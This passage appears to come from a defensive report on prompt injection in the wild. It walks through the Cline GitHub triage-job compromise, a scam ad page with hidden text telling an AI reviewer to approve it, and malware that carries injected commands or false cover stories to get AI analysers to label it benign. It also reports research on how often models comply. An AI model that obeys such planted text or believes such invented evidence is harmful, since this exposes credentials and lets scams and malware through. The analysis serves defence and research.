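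Meanwhile, anyone could see his test issues because the copy of the repository was public. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, to reconstruct what happened next. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue in Cline's real repository with a title that closely followed Khan's test wording. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed further test issues until 31 January.

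Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly release job failed several times in an unusual way. Khan had been checking Cline's public job records for signs that anyone was exploiting the flaw. The failures matched a trace left by a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks on the cache.

Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working tokens for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and had found no unauthorized releases.

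Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that the team had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token. The audit of past releases couldn't reveal the mistake either, because comparing published versions with the source code can reveal a stolen token only after somebody has used it.

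On 17 February, at 11:26 UTC, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the release came from an ordinary user account and lacked the verifiable record of origin that came with legitimate releases from Cline's automated system. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated by 19:30, so the package was live for about eight hours.

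| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Cline adds the triage job, 21 December | Cline removes it, 9 February | 50 |
| Khan's private report, 1 January | Removal | 39 |
| The attacker's issue, 28 January | Removal | 12 |
| First suspicious release failure, 31 January | Removal | 9 |
| Warning that tokens still work, 10 February | Unauthorized package, 17 February | 7 |

Evidence of the attack was public for 12 days without any response from Cline, and for the last nine days it included the failed releases. The issue's original title stayed on the page for only about five minutes, but GH Archive had recorded it. Cline could also have prevented the attack during the 27 days between Khan's report and the attacker's issue.

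The attacker, or whoever ended up with the token, published the unauthorized package twenty days after the issue was opened. A maintainer who had noticed the odd issue even a week later and replaced the right tokens would have prevented the release.

### How certain the chain is

Several links are well established. The flaw existed, and Khan's attack worked on a copy of the repository. Somebody tried the same attack on the real repository, and somebody later used a working npm token of the kind the nightly release job held.

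No published evidence directly shows that Claude followed the instructions in the 28 January issue, or that the token was stolen through the release job. On 9 February Khan wrote that the triage job was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. When he later added the unauthorized package to his timeline, he described its publisher as "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and then describes the use of the token, without citing a log of the theft.

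Bargury is more confident. He calls the issue the initial point of access and, with "high confidence", names the account that posted it as the one that stole the credentials and published the package. He has good evidence of the attempt because he recovered the issue's text and the altered package it pointed to. But the account had deleted the script that the package would have downloaded, and Bargury couldn't recover it. His evidence therefore shows what the attacker asked for, but not what Cline's machine did. He also dates the compromise of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared. If the tokens were stolen through the nightly job, the theft must have happened later, and the suspicious failures began only three days after the issue appeared.

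Press accounts tend to drop these qualifications. The Hacker News (2026) repeats Khan's description of the chain and adds that "this is exactly what happened", but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* keeps "reportedly".

The inference is still strong. The attacker used a technique that had worked on a copy of the same job, the traces in the release job fit the next step, and the stolen token was one that this route would have exposed. None of these accounts offers a rival explanation. The attacker's identity and motive are much less certain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and partly because the final package was harmless. But neither fact would be surprising if the attacker were someone else.

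### Downloads and damage

Many accounts cite a figure of about 4,000, which is StepSecurity's count of downloads. The title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* presents it as a count of computers, but one computer can download a package many times, and automated build systems often download a fresh copy for each run.

Ordinary traffic is enough to explain the number. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to and including the incident, which is nearly 14,000 a day, or about 4,650 in eight hours. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's security team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some machines did receive it. Nobody seems to have published a count of them.

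Cline rates the impact as low because the added software was legitimate, the package was available only briefly, and the code-editor extensions were unaffected. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agrees and thinks the incident was more like a prank than a serious attack. He sees no need for users to replace their passwords.

Likhith sees much more danger. OpenClaw can run commands and read files with wide permissions, and he describes it as a background service that survives a restart and could give an attacker lasting access. Plate says that the compromised package neither installed nor started that service. They disagree about the facts, and Plate's claim is more specific because it concerns this package rather than OpenClaw in general. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions older than 2026.1.29, but the Cline package fetched the latest version in mid-February,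 so the new installations presumably didn't have that flaw.

Bargury also objects to the low rating because whoever held the token could have published anything, including a program that stole passwords from every machine it reached. For some days before 9 February, the same person may also have held the tokens for the editor extensions, which have far more users and can update automatically. Cline deserves credit for replacing those two tokens in time. The attacker chose to make the npm package harmless, but a company can't count on that when it assesses a flaw.

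### Which single changes would have broken the chain

The attack needed every link to hold, so the project had several independent chances to stop it.

| Change | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Run Claude only for people with write access | A stranger's issue would not have started the job |
| Give the triage job no shell and no way to edit files | Claude could not have installed the attacker's package |
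| Keep the shared cache out of release jobs | Altered files would not have reached the tokens |
| Let npm accept releases only from the automated release system | The stolen token could not have published version 2.3.0 |
| Revoke the right npm token on 9 February | The same |

The first change would have defeated the purpose of the job, which was to answer strangers. The others would have had only small drawbacks. Khan notes that a release job without the cache takes a few minutes longer, and that triage mostly needs permission to read files, apply labels and post comments. Cline had already set up automated npm releases that each use a short-lived credential, but Plate concludes from the package's records that the project had not disabled its older, long-lived tokens. If it had, an attacker inside the release job might still have published something while the job was running, but could not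 have stolen a token and used it weeks later.

Khan also recommends using separate accounts for trial and real versions, which would have limited the theft to the trial versions but not prevented it.

It is less clear that keeping the issue's title out of the prompt would have helped. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to give the model only the issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. This separates the stranger's text from the project's instructions, but the model still has to read that text. Aikido tested Claude jobs that anyone could trigger, and Daelman reports that it was almost always possible to leak a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the text itself.

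Cline deleted the triage job, which was the most thorough remedy. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted content amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. He adds that future automation will have read-only access. Cline also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. After replacing a credential, the team now tests whether the old one still works instead of relying on a management page. When Rizwan wrote in late February, Cline was still setting up a formal process for handling security reports, with deadlines and a monitored inbox. This process may matter more than any of the technical repairs, given that Khan waited 39 days.

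### Similar jobs in other projects

Cline's settings were careless, but other projects had made similar mistakes. In December 2025, Daelman reported the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, most of which he did not name because they had not yet fixed it. He describes one case in detail, Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A model there sorted incoming issues, and it had access to several secret keys and permission to edit the issues. In Aikido's test, injected text made the model write its keys into the public text of an issue. The researchers used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, so they exposed no real keys. Google fixed the flaw within four days of their report.

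Wang and colleagues searched for the pattern on a much larger scale. They built a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach a model's prompt and then influence something that matters, and ran it on 13,392 jobs from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 jobs. The researchers checked each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the jobs examined. Of these flaws, 343 were previously unknown. In 86.5% of the exploitable jobs, an attacker's text could enter through the title or body of an issue.

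"Exploitable" here means that an attack path exists. The researchers didn't attack the live projects, and a given model might not follow the injected instructions. Still, the result shows that strangers faced few barriers. Only 21 of 1,033 add-ons for running AI models in GitHub jobs had an explicit setting for who could trigger them.

In 419 of the 496 exploitable jobs, the danger arose after the model had finished, when an ordinary program acted on its answer, for example by passing it to a script or changing something on GitHub. Such a job can be exploited even if the model has no tools of its own. OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex had a job of this type, in which a model proposed labels for each issue and a second step applied whatever the model returned. An attack on a pipeline that only produces labels may therefore do more than cause wrong labels. To prevent this, Wang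 and colleagues recommend a strict check of the model's answer, like the one in the invented mail sorter.

These flaws were slow to get fixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the previously unknown ones, in projects that looked active, but 102 of the repositories had no private channel for reports. They formally reported the other 85. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

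Whether the attacks work also depends on the model. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran real GitHub jobs in disposable repositories and attacked each one five times. When the injected text was in an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change), none of the tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 succeeded. Both attacks on the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded, as did one of four on each of two smaller Gemini models.

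This looks much better than Khan's experience with Opus 4.5, a model that GitInject did not cover. But the test used only a few attack texts, and as Isbarov and colleagues note, five failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The models also did much worse when the injected text arrived in a configuration file that was part of a pull request. The software around the model loads these files as the project's own guidance, and both such attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models. This mainly affects jobs that review code, since someone who files an issue cannot add a file to the project.

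GitInject also shows why a company could test its model thoroughly and still miss a flaw like Cline's. It ran the same 69 attack routes through three simulated test environments. Fourteen routes worked on real GitHub machines. AgentDojo, the benchmark on which the attention-based detectors had struggled, missed ten of these, and the other two simulators missed all fourteen. A simulated machine doesn't contain the credentials and other things that a real job leaves behind. Cline's shared cache was a similar weakness, because it was part of the model's surroundings and a test of the model alone would not reveal it.

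Attempts on live projects are rare, but some are tailored to their targets. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub stores but does not display. They found 43 attacks, of which 17 addressed a model that sorts issues. Nine named the tools or output fields of the job they targeted, so the attackers had studied the project's settings first. The most common aim was to steal secrets. One attack, from July 2026, targeted the Gemini CLI repository, which Google had repaired the previous year, and another addressed the labelling job at Codex. Nakibly and Babo do not report that either succeeded.

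When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack worked once they had removed the hidden comments from the text. Removing hidden comments is a simple and useful precaution, but it would not have protected Cline, because the attacker wrote the injected text in the issue's visible title. For the same reason, the census would not have counted that attack.

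## Advertisement review: a scam page that told the reviewer to approve it

Unlike Cline's attacker, a fraudster who wants to advertise doesn't need a pipeline that can run commands, because an "approved" label is enough to get a scam shown to customers.

In December 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a scam web page written to get an automated ad reviewer to approve it. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 analysis by the company's research team, Unit 42, calls it the first reported case of its kind, as far as the team knows.

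### The page and its hidden text

The page was an advertisement for "military glasses", written like an article. It offered a fake special discount and showed comments from made-up customers. Clicking the discount revealed a button that led to a shop on another site.

The page's code also contained text that shoppers couldn't see. The scammer presented this text as new instructions that replaced the reviewer's old ones, added that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, and repeated the word "approved" several times. A model that ignored the new instructions might still have counted the invented check in the advertisement's favour.

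Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the page. They carried the same basic message, but the page's author had hidden or disguised it in different ways and labelled the methods in the code. Some copies were in other languages. Another imitated the finished result of a review, apparently to make the software treat it as a genuine verdict.

The repetition makes sense if the attacker doesn't know how the reviewer works. Reviewing systems convert pages to text in different ways, and a copy that one system discards may reach the model in another. If each copy independently had only a 10% chance of getting through, at least one of the 24 would reach the model 92% of the time. Further copies probably add little once one has reached the model, and they make the page easier to catch. An honest advertiser has no reason to hide a statement about the advertisement's approval, so detecting even one copy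 is good grounds for rejecting the page.

### No confirmed success

Unit 42 inferred the target from the hidden text, which is addressed to a system that checks advertisements. It does not name a platform or a reviewer, and it says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 documented only an attempt, but several retellings wrongly report that it succeeded. AI Productivity describes the page as the first documented case of prompt injection "being used successfully" to defeat a commercial moderation system. SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* reports that the page manipulated a review agent into approving the advertisement. HEAL Security writes ambiguously of injection "being used to bypass" a review system. Unit 42 may have caused some of the confusion by calling the case a "bypass" in a heading and putting the qualification at the end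 of the section.

The retellings also get smaller details wrong. AI Productivity describes the 24 attempts as 24 separate techniques. Unit 42 found that 75.8% of the pages in its data contained a single injected text. SoftwareSeni describes these as pages "with no other content".

To prove that the attack worked, someone would have to show that the fraudster submitted the page to a platform whose reviewer uses a language model, that the hidden text reached this model, and that the model would otherwise have rejected the advertisement. Even finding the advertisement live on a large platform wouldn't prove the last point, since reviewers also mistakenly approve scams that have no hidden instructions.

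We also can't conclude that the attack failed, because a fraudster who got an advertisement approved this way would keep quiet about it, and the platform might never find out. Unit 42 says it has limited visibility into which techniques succeed, so it ranks attacks by the harm they would do if they worked.

### How a language model reviews an advertisement

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways, taken from earlier research, for a platform to use a language model as a reviewer. Developers can write the rules into the prompt and have the model apply them, train a model as a classifier on past decisions, or use a ready-made "guard" model built to recognise harmful content.

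When the prompt contains the rules, reviewing an advertisement is much like sorting mail, except that the model applies the platform's policy and its verdict decides whether the advertisement runs. A trained classifier may have no written rules for injected text to replace, but its verdict still depends on the advertiser's words.

The content can include more than text. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser would consider unsuitable. The models received frames from each video, its thumbnail image, the accompanying text and an automatic transcript, to approximate what human moderators see. Whoever uploads a video controls all of this material, and could in principle inject text as speech or as writing in an image.

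A reviewer also has to assume that some advertisers lie, so an advertiser's statement that its advertisement complies with the rules is not evidence that it does. The platform can check its own records to see whether a compliance team has cleared an advertisement. If the software did this before calling the model, there would be no reason for the model to accept a claim of prior approval in the page, though it might still accept one.

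In a 2024 conference paper, Google described a system that uses language models to review advertisements. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* cites it as an example of industrial use. But outsiders can't learn from a 2024 paper which model reads an advertiser's page today, or how many approvals now take effect without human review. Platforms increasingly combine automated classifiers with human review, so a language model's wrong verdict is not necessarily final. European law gives people some rights to information and appeal, but platforms describe their review systems only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the instructions on the military-glasses page could have worked on any of them.

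### Why a false approval is harder to notice than a false removal

When a reviewer wrongly removes an advertisement, the advertiser loses sales and notices that the ad isn't running. They can appeal, which gives the platform a reason to look at the decision again.

A wrong approval produces no such complaint. Only the fraudster knows the page contained injected text, and the people who see the advertisement don't know how the platform reviewed it. A buyer may realise weeks later that the glasses are worthless and complain to the shop or the bank rather than the platform. If the platform does hear of it, it can remove the advertisement as a scam without investigating why the reviewer approved it.

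Hijacked approvals are also hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 scam advertisements a day and its reviewer wrongly approves 500 of them, or 5%. If injected text gets another 20 approved, the total rises to 520, or 5.2%. Even a platform that could count every false approval would struggle to see the change, because the daily number would typically vary by about 22 through chance alone.

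The imbalance can also make the reviewer worse over time. A company that judges its reviewer mainly by successful appeals will notice false removals but not false approvals, so it will be tempted to make the reviewer more lenient, which helps the fraudster.

### How often injected text appears on the web

A single page is little evidence of how common the tactic is. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for injected text at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, mostly variations on a few known patterns such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and searched for all of them at once.

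They then had to discard pages that only discussed the attack, such as tutorials and news articles. Unit 42's analysis is one such page, and it opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational. In the Common Crawl data, only 43% of the matches were genuine injections.

About 12,100 of the roughly 15,300 confirmed injections came from Common Crawl. The researchers found the other 3,300 through targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which catalogue machines connected to the internet. Because those searches were targeted, they can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

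Those pages belonged to just 285 hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. The wording was also repetitive, with 95% of all cases following one of 54 templates in which only details such as a name or a number changed. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. This instruction is useless to an advertiser but makes sense for a site owner who wants to spoil the data that AI companies collect.

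Many of the injections were defensive. Khodayari and colleagues classified about 4,100 as meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work and about 3,100 as meant to expose automated visitors, counting some texts under more than one purpose. About 1,500 were meant to promote something, including 502 with demands for positive reviews. The researchers have no category for getting content past a moderator.

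In Unit 42's data, by contrast, such attempts made up 9.5% of the aims it identified, the third-largest share. Unit 42 gives no totals, so that could be only a few pages. It also draws on data from its company's security products, which probably includes more malicious sites than a general web archive does.

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that no visitor sees, such as comments in the code. More than half of the total were in header lines, the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Site owners had hidden much of the rest through the page's design, bringing the invisible share to 87%. A reviewer that reads only a page's text doesn't receive the header lines, so many of these injections couldn't affect it.

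### How page format affects compliance

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections the team had collected. They drew 100 distinct injections, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

The four formats were plain text, the page's full code, the server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The last column below leaves out trials that ended in an error.

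| Format | Followed injected text | Ended in an error | Followed, errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The three smallest models complied most often, in 24 of 300 plain-text trials (8.0%). The other groups of models complied in 2.4 to 3.4% of theirs.

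The researchers' explanation is that structure gives the model clues about where a sentence came from. In the page's code, the model can see that an instruction is inside a comment or an element that the browser won't display, which is an odd place for text meant for readers. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The invented mail sorter does the same conversion, which saves money and shortens the prompt but discards information that could have helped the model.

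Some of the apparent resistance was a failure to answer, because full code and server responses are long and some models ran out of room. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against treating the low compliance rates for these formats as robustness. Leaving out the errors changes the averages very little, but this correction is probably incomplete, because the small models struggled most with long inputs and were also the easiest to steer. The snapshot allows a fairer comparison because it rarely caused errors, and its compliance rate was still almost three quarters lower than for plain text.

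The difference may also be because some injected text never reached the model. A snapshot of the displayed page may leave out some hidden text, and conversion to plain text drops header lines and comments. If some plain-text trials therefore contained no injected text, the compliance rate in the remaining trials would be higher than 3.9%.

For a company, it doesn't matter much whether structure helps the model notice injected text or leads to its removal, as long as fewer attacks work. But both benefits depend on the attacker hiding the text, because a claim in an ordinary, visible paragraph has no suspicious position in the code. The seller of the glasses had a reason to hide commands addressed to a machine, since they might have put buyers off. A claim of prior approval could be shown openly, because shoppers are used to seals and certificates.

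### From summaries to approvals

The trials measured how often models abandoned a summary to do something else, but an ad reviewer doesn't write summaries for readers. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks could be more or less susceptible to injection.

The rate may be higher in advertisement review, for three reasons. Most of the collected texts were static and not aimed at any particular system, whereas the military-glasses page was written for a reviewer. Its claim was relevant to the reviewer's question, unlike a demand for random numbers in the middle of a summary. The attacker also needs to change only one word of the output. But a model trained on thousands of dishonest advertisements may be more suspicious than one that expects ordinary web pages.

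*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) comes closer to an approval decision because it tests models on multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a short instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer, and report that this fools models even on very simple questions. They warn that a student could use the same trick on a model that grades homework. The experiment was run no later than August 2025, so newer models may do better, but it suggests that a low rate in summaries doesn't carry over to a forced choice.

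The review itself may also use summaries. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) proposes a moderation method that separates understanding the content from learning the policy. If one model summarises an advertisement and another judges it from the summary, injected text can mislead the second model by distorting that summary. The figures from Khodayari and colleagues would be more relevant to such a design, though the second model might still reject a strange summary.

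Closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injected text in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six trials, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. A person reading the summary would still see the warning, but a reviewer that can output only "approved" or "rejected" can't pass it on unless the developers have added a place for it.

### What a keyword search misses

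Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and didn't examine text inside images. Common Crawl also covers little content behind logins, so it misses much of social media. And a site can show its injected text only to visitors that look like AI agents, so an archive's crawler receives a clean page.

Most of the researchers' search phrases were orders to replace the model's task outright, so their search was bound to find mainly such orders. It would rarely have matched text that persuades a model with invented facts. The injected text tried to replace the task in 99% of the cases they found, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion that such orders are nearly universal and that defences should look for them first.

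Hidden filler in email, like the padding in the campaign that Barracuda documented, contains no commands to the model either, so a search for commands would not find it. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* shows a fake cloud-storage renewal notice padded with marketing copy. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* mentions a phishing email that hid an entire romance novel, though the expert it interviewed had not seen the tactic work.

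### Google's scan and the trend

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match looked out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion by businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A smaller number of pages tried to steal data or delete files. Google considered these malicious attempts unsophisticated and didn't see much use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

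The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Changes in what Common Crawl collects each month might also explain part of the increase.

News coverage varied in accuracy. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) opens by claiming that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' agents, although Google reported only attempts. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* includes both findings in its title.

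Google's results agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues on the main point, that most injected text on the web is crude and much of it isn't criminal. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases and would have missed the same things.

Other companies have found more purposeful attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, though it found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered, a payment scam disguised as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers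 had to push their pages up the search results so that an AI agent might come across them. An advertiser can skip that step because submitting an advertisement is enough to have it reviewed.

The rate of injected text across the whole web is a poor guide for an advertising platform, because the people behind most web pages have nothing to gain from a model's verdict. Injected text can be far more common where people do have something to gain. According to Search Engine Journal, roughly 1% of a collection of 196,682 résumés contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate in Common Crawl. A platform needs to know what share of the advertisements submitted to it contain injected text, and it could measure this itself, including the ones it approved in the count.

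## Malware and résumé screening: false evidence in place of commands

The hidden text on the military-glasses page contained both a command to approve and a made-up compliance check to justify the approval. Tests on malware analysers show how well each tactic works on its own.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program named Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as something like an experiment or an isolated component. The program gathers data from the computer it runs on but only prints it to the screen. It also contains a few sentences telling language models to ignore their instructions and report that they have found no malware. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to evade AI-based detection.

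Check Point's researchers showed the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the order and carried on with the analysis. Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless* adds that Check Point's analysis system flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the injection attempt, so the order gave the analyser one more reason for suspicion. But the researchers thought the text was clumsy, so its failure doesn't show that a better-written order would fail too.

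### A cover story inside the file

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) made malware look harmless by adding false evidence rather than commands. In their test pipeline, an ordinary program extracts evidence such as the system functions a file uses, its readable text and its version number, without running the file. A language model then uses this evidence to label the file malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign.

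The researchers added a small block of text to real malware. The computer never executes the block, so the malware should work as before. The text describes the file as part of a security product and gives an innocent reason for each kind of suspicious behaviour, but it contains no instructions to the model. Security software often does watch other programs and start itself automatically, so the explanation fits the rest of the evidence.

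In a false-evidence attack, the injected text supplies invented facts. A model that believes them still follows its operator's prompt. It weighs the evidence, explains its reasoning and returns a verdict in the required format, but the verdict is wrong because it is based on the invented facts.

Choi and colleagues started with 50 malicious Windows programs and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled malicious in their original form. They then showed each modified file once to each of three models.

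| Model | Files labelled benign | Files labelled anything but malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 |

When the researchers replaced the story with explicit orders, Gemini labelled none of the 35 files benign.

The last column probably overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because it uses Gemini's verdicts on the original files as the baseline for all three models. The paper's comparison of confidence scores includes nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both with and without the story. If all nine are among the 35, the story lowered at most 16 of GPT-5.5 Pro's verdicts. Even a smaller number of downgrades would matter, because a "suspicious" file waits longer for a human analyst than a "malicious" one, and a pipeline that blocks only "malicious" files would let the "suspicious" one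 through.

The story worked best when it explained what the file does. A simpler version of the security-product story got 29 of the 35 files past Gemini, compared with 14 for a claim that the file was an academic sample and 18 for a claim that it belonged to an authorised security test. Both of those claims rely on trust in the file's author and explain little. The researchers also tried 40 malicious Linux programs, which looked more like software for hijacking connected devices than like security products. Gemini labelled 16 of them benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always still labelled them malicious.

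Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model and was the easiest to attack in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The results for the other two models suggest that newer models are much less susceptible to such stories. But the researchers finalised the text before the main test and made only one attempt per file, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

### Why a search for instructions finds nothing

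A detector that looks for commands finds none in a file that contains only false evidence. Training a model to treat marked text as data doesn't help either, because the model already treats the evidence as data and also treats it as true. The operator can't tell the model to ignore the file's content, because the model's task is to judge the file by that content.

How much a claim should count depends on how often each kind of file would make it:

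odds of malware after the claim = odds before × (share of malware that makes the claim / share of harmless files that make it)

Suppose that 90% of files with certain functions are malware, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that, among files with those functions, 1% of the malware and 50% of the harmless files contain a convincing, detailed description of the file as security software. The odds that a file with such a description is malware are then 9 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.18, a probability of about 15%, so it is reasonable to believe the description.

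This changes once malware authors learn which claims the analyser accepts. If half of them add the same claim, it becomes as common in malware as in harmless files, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. An analyser that still treats it as rare in malware will usually be wrong when it accepts the claim.

These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly. But the example shows why a claim that was informative can become worthless when people have a reason to fake it. Anyone can write a company's name into a file. A valid digital signature from that company is much better evidence, because an outsider would normally have to steal the company's signing key to produce one.

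### Checking the claims

Choi and colleagues tested a prompt that warned Gemini that an attacker could control a file's text and details, and told it to treat the file's claims about itself as unproven. With this prompt, Gemini judged 15 of the 35 files benign, down from 29. That is a large improvement for a few sentences, but a model that still accepts the false evidence in 43% of cases is not safe to rely on.

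The prompt was not tested on harmless files, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. Genuine security products have descriptions much like the cover story, and a model given the prompt might flag some of them as malware. A company would need to know that rate before deciding whether to use the prompt.

The researchers also recommend checking claims before the model sees them. An ordinary program could inspect the file's digital signature and report to the model whether the signature supports the claimed origin, contradicts it or is inconclusive. This is the more promising defence because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. But nobody has yet tested it against this attack, and it would help little with the many legitimate programs that have no signature.

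Another option is to have fixed rules decide the verdict instead of the model. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a separate study by the researcher who led the work on ALIBI, had models list their findings about a file, which fixed rules then turned into a score. In a test with 1,195 programs and six models, this was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than asking the model for a verdict. However, the stored findings let someone trace a verdict and apply new rules later.

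The study did not include cover stories, but under its fixed rules one could help an attacker by convincing the model to report a finding that suggests the file is harmless. Such a finding subtracts 1.5 points, multiplied by a severity factor of up to 1.5. The most it can subtract is therefore 2.25 points, slightly more than the 2.2 points that a suspicious system function of medium severity adds.

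### Where injection shades into ordinary deception

Two padded phishing emails that Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described in May 2026 are a borderline case. One hid wording from a real Adidas newsletter, and the other hid a scene from a romance novel. The hidden text doesn't give the model instructions or make any claim about the email.

Sublime's system caught both emails, and its language-model analyst flagged the irrelevant story as a way to evade filters. The company did not see the tactic work, although Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week. Hackread's title, *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, suggests that the emails got through.

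Bertiger and Wescott count the padding as indirect prompt injection. The familiar kind, in which text orders the model to disregard its instructions, makes up less than 1% of what they see, so injection in email would look very rare if the definition required an order. Their broader definition includes an old spammers' technique that security researchers at Cisco Talos call hidden text salting and describe as widespread in malicious email.

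Hidden characters are a reason to look more closely at a message, but they don't show what its sender was trying to do. Microsoft (2026) searched for prompt injection in email with a rule that matched certain invisible characters, and found finance-themed phishing that used them to get past filters. A simpler version of the rule had also matched the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters.

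Deception does not depend on hidden text either. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, used a phishing detector that caught 99.7% of unaltered phishing emails. Adding harmless words to the end of an email changed the verdict in 0.7% of cases, and adding them to the beginning changed it in 3.8%. When a language model rewrote the emails as polished business correspondence, 11.7% got past the detector. Rewriting was about three times as effective as adding words to the beginning, even though few people would call a well-written fraudulent email an injection.

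Some malware contains text that falls between commands and false evidence. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware that the researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. These messages give false information about the model's own session rather than the file, apparently to make the model abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS does not report that they ever worked.

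Defenders benefit from distinguishing a model that follows instructions in untrusted text from one that treats the text's claims as true, though there may be no sharp line between injection and deception. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, calls the first failure authority confusion and the second evidence confusion, and tests a separate defence for each.

In the first test, two models each analysed 20 programs with planted text that suggested an unsafe action. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, so instructions can still work when they look like ordinary technical notes. Presenting the text explicitly as data reduced this to 15 cases. A permission check outside the model then blocked all 15 and still allowed all 40 legitimate requests from the analyst.

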